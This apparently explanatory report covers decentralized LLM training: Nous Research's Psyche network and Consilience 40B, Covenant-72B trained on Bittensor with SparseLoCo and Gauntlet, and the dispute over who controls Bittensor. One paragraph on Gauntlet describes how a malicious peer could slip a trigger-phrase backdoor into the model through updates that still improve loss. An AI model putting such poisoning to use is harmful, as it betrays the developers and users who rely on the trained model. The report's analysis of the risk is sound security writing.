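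Nous therefore checks whether two sets of results are similar enough. It combines three measures: how much the sets overlap, how far apart their values are in total, and in how many positions they differ. An attacker could get around any one of these alone, for example by shuffling the values within a set. The limits are also hard to choose, because the network will reject honest clients if they are too strict, and an attacker could push the model slightly in the same direction at every step if they are too loose. When Nous published the design, it had a theoretical model for verification but called a practical version "still an open problem".

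INTELLECT-2's fingerprints work only on text, so they wouldn't help Psyche's clients detect bad updates. Until the clients can do that reliably, someone has to decide whose machines to trust. Nous Research said in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* that it would at first whitelist compute and screen providers centrally, then move to a permissionless network over time. It asked people who wanted to join a run to get in touch.

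### Consilience 40B

Nous had already tested the software in 2024 on a 15-billion-parameter model, using machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. The test lasted more than 11,000 steps, and the organizers added machines from data centers during it.

For Consilience, the first run on the Psyche network itself, Nous Research planned to train a model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The full run would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 80 times the compute for INTELLECT-1.

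This model was too large for home computers, although Nous advertised Psyche as open to consumer hardware. Nous described it as small enough to train on a single DGX or HGX, Nvidia servers that typically hold eight data-center GPUs. At the memory per parameter that Douillard and colleagues gave for a 100-billion-parameter model, training this one would need about 440 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card has 32.

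The run covered only a fraction of the planned data. The technical report on Covenant-72B, a later model from a rival network, evaluated Consilience at about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. The compute up to that point was:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is nearly five times the total for INTELLECT-1 and almost three times the lowest of the main compute thresholds. But Consilience scored only 24.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test on which guessing would earn about 25%. The evaluators had a competing model to promote, though anyone can check their result because the weights are public.

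The amount of training doesn't explain such a low score, since INTELLECT-1 and Meta's smaller LLaMA both scored more than ten points higher with much less compute. The data may be part of the reason, because Nous chose broad datasets over ones designed to raise test scores. It also planned to release a first version without annealing, a final stage of training that usually improves scores on such tests. The compression could also have done some harm. Peng and colleagues found no loss of quality at moderate settings, but their largest model was about one thirty-fourth the size of Consilience. These causes are hard to separate without a conventionally trained copy of Consilience.

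### From one large run to several small ones

Nous Research said the Consilience run had verified that large models could be trained over internet connections, and called it the largest distributed pretraining run ever by model size and dataset size. It said it was now "moving from provability to performance" because its main aim was to produce high-quality models.

Speed may have been another reason, though Nous doesn't mention it. The Psyche Foundation, which publishes the network's models on Hugging Face, dates the starting weights April 30, 2025, and last updated the trained weights on August 14. If the run covered 1.2 trillion tokens between those dates, the full 20 trillion would have taken almost five years at the same pace.

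Nous planned to follow Consilience with ablations, small experiments that each change one part of a training recipe. By November 2025 the Psyche Foundation had published six models of about 4 billion parameters, whose names correspond to different mixtures of training data. Several mixtures include FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text. Nous apparently also thought its data needed improvement.

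The company also said it would use Psyche to train a version of Hermes 4, its main model series, from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. This required new software, since Psyche had previously supported only pretraining. Nous has continued to release models under its own name. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes one that it made in November 2026 by further training an Alibaba model to reinforce "Western values". A new Nous model may not have been trained on Psyche, however, since the company can also use ordinary clusters.

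Outsiders probably still need approval to contribute. Nous gave no date for the move to permissionless participation, and no thread title on its forum up to January 2026 announces it. In October 2025, a forum user building a computer with a new gaming card asked whether people like them would get to contribute in any meaningful way. The forum is fairly weak evidence, since Nous could have announced the change elsewhere. But opening the network would also require a working method of verification, which Nous didn't have when it launched Psyche.

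### The company and the foundation

Nous raised its early money for decentralized training. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) reported that Paradigm, a cryptocurrency-focused investment firm, supplied almost all of a $50 million round in April 2025. Nous had previously raised $20 million. The new round valued the company's crypto token at $1 billion.

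By 2026 Nous had another main product, Hermes, an AI agent that it released in February and that shares its name with the company's models. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund and others had invested another $90 million, at a valuation of $1.5 billion according to the Wall Street Journal. Nous will spend the money on a business version of the agent. Like Prime Intellect, Nous has raised its largest round for something other than collective training.

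The Psyche Foundation looks like a separate body from Nous. Its Hugging Face profile is labeled "non-profit", but that doesn't establish whether it is a registered legal entity, or in which country. The members listed there include Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, whom Nous named as its own chief scientist and chief technology officer when it announced Psyche. In November 2025 the account "emozilla" was uploading the foundation's new models, and that name is also in one of the two Nous email addresses on the DeMo paper. The foundation may have its own legal duties, but there is little sign that different people run it.

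Other companies have also worked on the network. LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* announced that LambdaClass, a software company, would help develop Psyche. Writing part of the code wouldn't by itself give LambdaClass control over a training run.

### What the contract controls and what people control

The table divides the six functions between the smart contract and the people involved in Consilience.

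| Function | What the smart contract does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Begins training when enough clients connect | Nous chose the model, data and planned length |
| Admitting contributors | Keeps the list of participants and drops machines that stop responding | Nous screened the providers |
| Supplying compute | Helps assign the work at random | Approved providers ran the machines |
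| Paying for it | Was meant to support rewards for GPU owners | Probably Nous and the providers, in unknown shares |
| Holding and publishing the weights | Stores a link to the latest copy | Clients held copies; the Psyche Foundation published |
| Stopping the run | Pauses when too few clients or witnesses remain | Nous moved on to other models; providers could withdraw |

Nous doesn't say in its description of the design who can create or pause a run, or who can change the contract. On Solana, whoever holds a program's upgrade key can replace its code, unless the developers have permanently given up that power. If Nous or the foundation holds the key, it could rewrite the admission rules or add an off switch. The contract would then give little more protection from the company's control than a program on the company's own server.

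The end of Consilience is some indirect evidence of who was in charge. Training pauses automatically if clients leave, an epoch ends or too few witnesses report. None of these rules would end a run because its organizer had new research priorities, yet Consilience ended and Nous moved on to other models. Either someone was able to halt the run, or the approved providers withdrew their machines. Either way, people made the decision, and Nous announced it as its own.

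Because a blockchain handles Psyche's scheduling, its clients could in principle keep training if Nous's servers failed, as long as they still had the data. INTELLECT-2 needed Prime Intellect's orchestrator to assign tasks. But Nous still did most of an operator's other work for Consilience, and it is easy to identify as the accountable operator.

Responsibility would be harder to assign in a fully open version of Psyche. If anyone could create a run, Nous might be responsible only for the software, and whoever chose the model and data would be the more obvious operator. That person could be hard to find. Psyche's machines already identify each other by self-generated cryptographic keys, so without a whitelist, participants might never have to reveal who they were.

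## Covenant-72B, trained by anonymous participants on Bittensor

Covenant AI, a group that built its training software on the Bittensor blockchain, let anyone send updates to Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, without applying or giving their name. It had a validator test whether the updates improved the model, and it rewarded useful ones with newly issued tokens. Nous Research, by contrast, kept a whitelist on Psyche because its clients had no reliable way to detect a bad update. Covenant AI, which has since left Bittensor, described the finished model in a technical report in March 2026.

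### How Bittensor pays for work

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019 to adapt Bitcoin's mechanics to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Bitcoin pays people whose computers secure its ledger, while Bittensor pays people whose computers do other work, such as running or training models. According to Bittensor's white paper, these workers "can exist globally and anonymously" (quoted in *Bittensor Protocol*, 2025, a critical study of the network).

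Bittensor consists of many separate markets called subnets, each with its own task. Bittensor's *The network* describes the main roles:

- The owner registers the subnet, decides what kind of work earns a reward, and controls its settings.
- Miners do the work.
- Validators score the miners. They need enough stake, meaning tokens that they or their backers have committed to the subnet.

The work happens on ordinary computers outside the blockchain. The chain records who is taking part, combines the validators' scores and pays everyone. According to Learn Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets*, the subnet's creator maintains its detailed rules in a code repository, also outside the chain.

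The payments are newly issued tokens, called emissions. Bittensor creates 0.5 TAO, its main token, every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day. Until December 2025 it created twice as many. It divides the new TAO among the subnets by a formula that includes the price of each subnet's own token (Taostats' *Tao Emission* describes the latest revision, from July 2026). Each subnet's owner gets 18% of that subnet's newly issued tokens, the miners get 41%, and the validators and their backers get 41% (Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the full rules).

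Validators often disagree, so the chain weights their scores by stake and lowers any score to the highest level that validators with about half the stake support. If validators with 60% of the stake think a miner deserves a tenth of the rewards and a validator with the other 40% thinks it deserves half, the chain reduces the higher score to a tenth. This prevents validators with a minority of the stake from overpaying a miner they favor, but anyone with most of the stake can largely decide what each miner earns.

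A subnet normally has 256 slots for miners and validators. When it is full, a newcomer who pays the registration fee replaces the lowest-ranked participant. No one has to approve the newcomer, but the newcomer has a limited time to prove more useful than another participant.

### A run of about three months

Covenant AI was first called Templar and kept that name for its pretraining platform on Subnet 3. It had already trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters when it launched the 72-billion-parameter run on September 12, 2025, aiming for at least 1.2 trillion tokens (Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*). The model follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. It was trained almost entirely on DCLM, a public collection of web text, with a short annealing stage at the end on 14.2 billion tokens of better data.

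The total came to about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run used:

6 × (7.27 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is eight times INTELLECT-1's compute, about 1.7 times Consilience's, and nearly five times the lowest of the main compute thresholds.

Covenant AI's report gives no end date for pretraining. The run took 6,190 rounds, and a typical round lasted about 21 minutes, for a total of about 91 days. If nothing interrupted the training, it would have ended in mid-December 2025. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* announced the end of pretraining before fine-tuning began. The March report includes the fine-tuned model, so pretraining must have ended some time before that report.

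The token count is also an estimate, because miners send in only their updates and nobody else can see exactly how much text they processed. Templar Research multiplied the number of active miners by the amount of text each was supposed to process, then corrected for failed uploads. Without any correction, the report's averages give about 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the official total. Some miners also improved their code and trained faster than expected. The true compute could therefore be somewhat higher than 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but probably not enough to change any of these comparisons.

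The run's total compute, averaged over 91 days, is about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 15 times higher. At that speed the run would have taken six days, so Epoch AI's figure is probably much too high.

### SparseLoCo: sending 64 values out of 4,096

SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's long intervals with small messages like Psyche's. In Covenant-72B, one round worked like this:

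1. Each peer trained its copy of the model for 30 inner steps, using 192 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step, and computed its pseudo-gradient.
2. It added 95% of the leftovers from earlier rounds, as error feedback.
3. It divided the result into chunks of 4,096 values and picked the 64 largest in each, ignoring plus and minus signs.
4. It rounded each of these values to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits, and added 12 bits to record its position in the chunk.
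5. It uploaded the compressed values and saved the rest as leftovers.
6. All the peers averaged the uploads that the validator had selected and applied the average, so they began the next round with identical models.

The saving is easy to calculate for one chunk:

uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

For the whole model, compression shrank each update from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Positions take up six-sevenths of the compressed message. A more elaborate code could have cut each position from 12 bits to about 7.4, but Covenant AI found that the extra processing wasn't worth it.

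The obvious way to discard more than 98% of the values in each round is to send only the largest ones. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that this approach made the model much worse with DiLoCo, because of the momentum in its outer step. They removed the momentum and relied on the leftovers, which have a similar effect.

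They tested this explanation separately. Removing the outer momentum from ordinary DiLoCo raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 2.760 to 2.868. When each peer kept its own momentum and regularly deleted the largest values from it, much as SparseLoCo does with its leftovers, the loss was 2.761. The momentum evidently matters, but peers don't need to share it or keep all of it.

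The next table compares methods on a model with 512 million parameters, trained by eight workers on 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps. The third column shows the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of values sent | Total sent by each worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 100% | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
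| DiLoCo | 100% | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, the basis of Psyche's method | 0.78% | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo almost matched conventional training with the larger messages, while sending about 900 times less data, but did slightly worse than DiLoCo with the smaller ones. Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of the values, a share between those two settings, and exchanged updates half as often. The largest model that Sarfi and colleagues tested had 2 billion parameters, so the run on Bittensor also tested whether the method would work on a model 36 times that size.

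The peers trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. By comparison, INTELLECT-1's machines needed nearly eight minutes to synchronize a much smaller model across three continents.

However, 70 seconds is too short for the connection speeds Covenant AI assumed, which were 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads at each node. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes almost two and a half minutes, and downloading updates from 19 other peers takes about ten. The time would be much closer to 70 seconds if the limits applied separately to each of a peer's eight GPUs, but the peer would then have 4 gigabits per second for downloads, which few homes have.

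### Gauntlet: paying for updates that help

TOPLOC, the method that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-2, checks whether a contributor ran the right calculation. Gauntlet, the reward system for Covenant-72B, checks whether the result is any use. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe its central test. A validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of one peer's update, and measures the loss again:

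score = loss before the update − loss after it

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the peer scores 0.003. A harmful update gets a negative score. The validator doesn't have to repeat the peer's training, which would take as much computing as the peer used.

Individual scores are noisy, and the validator has time to test only a few peers in each round (five in the first run to use Gauntlet). It therefore treats each round as a match between the peers it tests and keeps a running rating for each, much as chess organizations do for players. In simulations, a peer that processed twice as much text soon got a higher rating than the others, and one that had fallen three steps behind soon got a lower one.

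Because everyone can download everyone else's updates, a miner could copy another's work and submit it before the deadline, or register under several names and send the same update from each. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each miner its own portion of text and measures how the miner's update affects the model on that portion and on a random one. An honest miner's update usually improves the model more on the assigned text, because it was computed from that text. A copied update was computed from someone else's text, so it lacks this advantage, and the copier's score drops toward zero over several rounds.

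The validator also runs quick checks on many more peers. It ignores late or badly formatted updates, and it compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own to see whether their models still match. In the original design, each failed check cut part of the peer's score by 25%, so a peer that failed five in a row kept less than a quarter of that part. Payments were also proportional to the square of the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score. Someone with ten GPUs therefore earned more by running them as one strong peer than as ten weak ones.

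The designers learned to limit any single peer's influence partly from an attack on an earlier run. A miner disrupted that run one Christmas Day by sending updates with enormous values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem, according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*. In Covenant-72B, the software rescaled each update relative to the median size, then averaged up to 20 updates per round with equal weight. Each peer therefore had about a twentieth of the influence in a full round.

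Before the 72-billion-parameter run, Covenant AI used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a conventionally trained copy, and was within half a point of that copy on two other tests. The miners may have used considerably more text, though. Lidin and colleagues estimate that they used between 100 and 200 billion tokens, while the conventional copy used 120 billion.

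Gauntlet is better at detecting useless work than subtle sabotage. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss some malicious behavior, and that one bad update could do damage before the peer's score fell. Its test measures only how well the model predicts ordinary text. A peer could in principle send an update that slightly improved those predictions while training the model to misbehave when its input contained a rare phrase. Equal weighting would dilute such an update, but an attacker could send one every round from several registrations.

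### Twenty peers, seventy identities and no home computers

Accounts of the run give very different numbers of participants. Covenant AI's page for the downloadable model says "20+", while TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* says "70+". Both are right, because they count different things:

| What the number counts | Peers |
|---|---|
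| Most updates the system would combine in one round | 20 |
| Average number of updates it did combine | 16.9 |
| Average number of peers sending updates | 24.4 |
| Different registration numbers that contributed over the whole run | At least 70 |

The system kept more peers active than it needed so that others could fill in when one dropped out. On average, about seven peers in each round did work that had no effect on the model.

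The number of separate people or firms behind the run could be higher or lower than 70. Covenant AI treats 70 as a minimum because a registration number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several registrations, a possibility that worried Gauntlet's designers.

Covenant AI expected every peer training Covenant-72B to have at least eight B200s, a newer generation of Nvidia's data-center chips than the H100. A full round involved at least 160 B200s, compared with INTELLECT-1's maximum of 112 H100s. Based on the memory figures Douillard and colleagues gave for a larger model, training Covenant-72B takes roughly 800 gigabytes, or the memory of about 25 high-end gaming cards. Descriptions of Templar can also mislead readers about the hardware. Learn Bittensor says that people can contribute "their individual GPUs", although it adds that miners on the earlier run needed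 powerful H100s.

Each peer uploaded its updates to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, rather than sending them directly to other peers. It posted a key on the blockchain so that others could download them. This avoided problems with firewalls and gave every update a reliable timestamp, but it also made the run dependent on one provider, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. It may also have made the peers less anonymous than they were on Bittensor, because Cloudflare probably had account or billing details for many of them.

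### How good the model is

Covenant AI retested the two earlier collective models alongside two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters: K2, an open model from the LLM360 project, and LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Scores are percentages, and the models saw no worked examples before answering. Prime Intellect's own test gave INTELLECT-1 a higher MMLU score, 37.5%, which shows how much the testing method can matter. The compute figures come from the usual formula.

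| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Participation | Whitelisted | Whitelisted | Permissionless | One organization | One organization |
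| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
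| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scored higher than both earlier collective models on every test, although its lead over INTELLECT-1 on OpenBookQA was tiny. It scored higher than the conventional models on some tests and lower on others. LLaMA-2-70B used about 1.75 times as much training compute, so these are good results for a model that anonymous participants trained over the internet.

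Covenant AI warns in *Covenant-72B* that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, tokenizers and training recipes. Just before the annealing stage, its model scored 62.5% on MMLU, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. The score rose to 67.1% after annealing, which used only 1.3% of the tokens but included instructions, code and math. Its HellaSwag score fell slightly over the same stage. The lead on MMLU is therefore probably due to the annealing data, and is weak evidence about SparseLoCo or the miners.

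A fairer comparison comes from the middle of the run, when Covenant-72B and K2 had each seen 420 billion tokens. Templar Research's *Covenant72B* reports that Covenant-72B scored 47.5% on MMLU, against 50.0% for K2, and 77.1% on HellaSwag, against 78.2%. Covenant-72B led on ARC-Challenge, 53.8% to 45.7%. The two models were still trained on different data, but these scores show no sign that low-communication training caused a large loss of quality.

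Covenant AI also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model on another 14.8 billion tokens. It did better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B at following instructions (64.7% on IFEval, against 45.5% and 40.7%) and on competition math. It did worse than K2's version on grade-school math (63.9% against 79.0%) and worse than both on two tests of multistep reasoning.

All of these rival models were old by the time the report came out. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. The chat version handles only 8,192 tokens at a time, and Covenant AI deliberately left examples of step-by-step reasoning out of its instruction data. INTELLECT-3, which came out four months before the report, could already handle long software tasks.

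### Who controlled the run

Covenant AI made most of the important decisions about the run, so TAO Daily's description of it as having "no single owner, and no gatekeeping" is true of registration but not of the run as a whole.

| Function | What participants and Bittensor did | What Covenant AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Supplied the blockchain and a community of miners | Chose the model, data and training method, and launched the run |
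| Admitting contributors | Let anyone register for a fee; a validator chose whose updates counted | Designed the scoring rules |
| Supplying compute | Miners supplied the GPUs for pretraining | Did the final tuning outside the network |
| Paying for it | Miners covered their own costs; Bittensor paid them in new tokens | Set the terms on which miners earned a share |
| Holding and publishing the weights | Every peer held a full copy; the leading validator kept the official one | Published the weights under a license that allows almost any use |
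| Stopping the run | Miners could leave at any time | Decided when to begin annealing and when to finish |

Payment most clearly distinguishes this run from the earlier ones. INTELLECT-1 depended largely on donors, whereas Covenant-72B's miners earned tokens that Bittensor created for the purpose, so neither Covenant AI nor any customer had to pay them directly. In effect, TAO holders and investors in the subnet's token bore much of the cost, because new tokens dilute the value of existing ones. Many of them probably did not know what the subnet was training.

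Covenant AI also adjusted the run during training. Around inner step 80,000, fewer peers were taking part than planned, so it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow more time. When progress stalled around step 110,000, it cut the size of the outer updates by 35%. It also shortened the training window when it noticed miners had become faster, and revised the reward rules to discourage late submissions.

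Miners ran their own machines, could change their own code and were free to leave, so Covenant AI couldn't force them to accept any of this. But a miner who ignored a new setting would soon have a slightly different model from the validator's, fail the quick checks and stop earning. Lidin and colleagues describe this as an advantage of the design because it lets control measures spread easily through the network.

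Covenant AI is easy to identify as the accountable operator. Its report lists nine authors and an email address, and its updates advertised engineering jobs. Its legal form is less clear, since Templar Research calls it "a community". The miners would be much harder to find, but they had no say over the data or the model's design, and each had little influence on the result.

The leading validator is a harder case. Under Gauntlet, one validator, normally the one with the most stake, listed which updates to use and kept the official copy of the model. When that validator ran out of memory during the run, other peers lost their place in the training. Templar Research says the role could go to "the most trustworthy" validator instead, so Covenant AI may have had some say in the choice. If stake alone determined who got the role, anyone with enough money could have bought the most powerful position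 in the run.

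## The dispute over who controls Bittensor

Covenant AI announced on April 9, 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor, about a month after publishing its report on Covenant-72B. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote on X that Bittensor had attracted builders and investors by promising that no single entity controlled it, and that this promise was "a lie". He blamed Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, known online as Const. Covenant AI had operated Subnet 3 for pretraining, Subnet 39 for computing power, and Subnet 81 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Dare was right, someone outside the company could have interfered with its training runs all along.

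### What each side said

Dare made four accusations, which The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that night. Steeves replied on X the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do that; he sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which affected emissions as any sale would | Nothing beyond the sales |
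| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability | Steeves intervened |
| He declared the team's infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone | He wasn't sure what this meant | Nothing |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves sold tokens |

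Steeves did not respond to Dare's broader claim that he effectively controlled the three people who approve changes to the network's code.

Steeves had earlier backed Covenant AI. The owner of another subnet, who goes by Fish, said that Steeves built the first versions of Subnets 3 and 81, handed them to Dare and helped pay for the work. Fish also said Steeves had sold about 5% of his token holdings. Steeves's own figure is a percentage of something else, so the two are hard to compare. TAO Daily reported these remarks in *The Bittensor Schism* (2026). It is a Bittensor community outlet, but it also noted that even harsh critics of Dare's exit saw some merit in his complaints about governance.

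TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reported a later low of about $253, by which point TAO had lost close to $900 million in market value. Dare's own selling probably contributed. Within hours he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. TAO Daily identified two main transfers in the public record, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reported that Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO on the open market, which would have pushed down TAO's price directly. The whole network issues about that much new TAO in ten days.

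Many investors called the exit a "rug pull", crypto slang for insiders cashing out at everyone else's expense. But the sale is weak evidence about the accusations, since someone who had honestly lost faith in Bittensor would also have wanted to sell. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training elsewhere and soon announce new projects.

### How selling tokens can cut a subnet's pay

Steeves's account of emissions fits the rules of the time. According to a February 2026 roadmap (Bittensor, 2026), each subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much TAO flowed in or out as people bought and sold the subnet's token. A large holder could therefore reduce a subnet's income just by selling. Steeves may have needed no special access to do this, but his sales could still have worked as pressure, as Dare complained. By the same rule, Dare's much-criticized sale would have reduced the income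 of the miners he left behind.

Steeves also said he sold because the subnets were not running and were burning nearly all their rewards, meaning they destroyed the tokens instead of paying them out. He was right about the burning on Subnet 3. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains that the subnet burned 50% of miners' rewards during the 72-billion-parameter run and almost all of them afterward. But Subnet 3 was still partly active. It was holding a contest called Crusades, in which miners submitted training code and validators measured how efficiently the code used a standard set of GPUs.

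### Who can change or stop the network

A much smaller group can change the rules. Bittensor's blockchain has a privileged level of access called sudo, which lets its holder replace the chain's code. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) says that sudo belongs to the Triumvirate, a set of three keys held under the Opentensor Foundation, the organization that created the network. Any two keyholders can act without the third. According to the roadmap, the keyholders are trusted developers who were appointed by the foundation and have held their keys since early in Bittensor's history. Neither document names them, so it is unclear whether Steeves is one.

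Nobody else has a formal vote. Under the system described in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the Triumvirate's proposals needed approval from more than half of a Senate of leading validators. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate from the code.

Two keyholders could therefore rewrite the emissions formula or cut off a particular subnet, which supports Dare's complaint that a few people control the network. One keyholder could not do this alone, so Steeves's statement that he can't suspend emissions could be true even if he holds a key, unless another keyholder reliably does what he wants. Dare says the Triumvirate does work that way in practice, but the public documents don't show whether this is true.

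The foundation also controls the machines that add new blocks to the chain. Bittensor uses proof of authority, in which only approved machines can add blocks, whereas anyone can compete to add one to Bitcoin. The validators who score miners on each subnet have a separate job. Under the roadmap, elected validators would take over block production, and the foundation would then lose its direct control.

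The foundation has already stopped the whole network once. In July 2024 a thief emptied users' wallets with the help of a fake version of Bittensor's software, which had copied their private keys. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline for July 2, in UTC:

- At 7:06 p.m., the thief began transferring funds.
- At 7:26 p.m., the foundation noticed an unusual volume of transfers.
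- At 7:41 p.m., it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which prevented any machine from connecting to the chain and halted all transactions.

The thief took about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* quotes a Discord administrator called "const" telling users that "we" had "fully halted transactions on-chain". Transactions had still not resumed a day and a half later.

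The halt was a reasonable response to a theft, but it shows how quickly the foundation could act against every subnet at once. A halt like this would stop new registrations and payments. Miners' GPUs could keep running, because training happens outside the blockchain, but miners who expect to be paid would probably not continue for long.

### New rules for replacing a subnet's owner

On the night Covenant AI left, Steeves proposed that a subnet's investors should be able to move it to a new owner. In the resulting system, called conviction, investors lock up their subnet tokens to support a candidate. The candidate's score depends on how many tokens they lock and for how long.

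The developers introduced conviction in stages. According to TAO Daily's *Conviction is live*, in May 2026 it was only a signal of support, and nobody could yet take over a subnet. Takeovers became possible in July. According to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), a subnet had to be more than a year old, and the total conviction behind all candidates had to exceed 10% of its outstanding tokens. The leading candidate then became the owner and received the owner's share of emissions. A stricter rule took effect on August 14, under which a single candidate needs more than 18% of the eligible tokens, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026).

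Owners are hard to remove under this rule because a challenger's tokens take about 43 days to reach 63% of their full weight, while the owner's count immediately. An attentive owner with enough tokens can therefore always respond in time. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimates the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The August change raised the median cost from 1,765 to 3,915 TAO. On 21 subnets, a challenger could not buy enough tokens in one purchase at any price. No challenger was leading on any of the 88.

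Conviction gives investors some power over subnet owners but none over the keyholders, who still sign the upgrades. A plan to limit the keyholders' power was not yet in force in August. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), a change to the network would go through three steps:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits it.
2. At least two of the three Triumvirate members approve it within seven days.
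3. Up to 32 leading validators and subnet owners review it for one to two days. It takes effect unless at least 51% of them vote to cancel it.

This would let outsiders block a change but not make one against the Triumvirate's wishes. The February roadmap would have gone further by letting each of the two reviewing groups replace one Triumvirate member every six months. Under the August plan, a change of membership would also have to go through the three steps, so the current members could refuse to be replaced.

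Steeves had said in May that the new system would arrive that summer. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, he also said that proposers could then vote to disable emissions on subnets that were clearly abusing the system. Dare had accused him of doing much the same thing without a vote.

The Opentensor Foundation intends to dissolve itself. Steeves said Canadian lawyers found this unusual, because chief executives aren't supposed to want to destroy their own companies. This suggests he was speaking as the foundation's head. The network's code has already moved to an account called RaoFoundation. Dissolving the foundation would remove an obvious organization to hold responsible, but it wouldn't by itself take the keys away from the people who have them.

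### From a shared run to a contest

Steeves reopened Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic on April 13, four days after Covenant AI left. Teutonic began with a new model of 0.9 billion parameters and didn't keep the method that had produced Covenant-72B, which was already finished. The subnet kept its supply of new tokens and its slots for miners after the team that had built its best-known model left, but the training project was a different one.

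Dare still had the subnet's owner key, and Steeves warned people not to buy its token until they had resolved the matter. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) doesn't explain how Steeves could rebuild a subnet without that key. He probably could because a subnet's detailed rules are in software outside the blockchain, so the subnet changes when its validators switch to different software. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* says that if validators refuse to cooperate after a hostile takeover, the new owner gets a key but not a working subnet.

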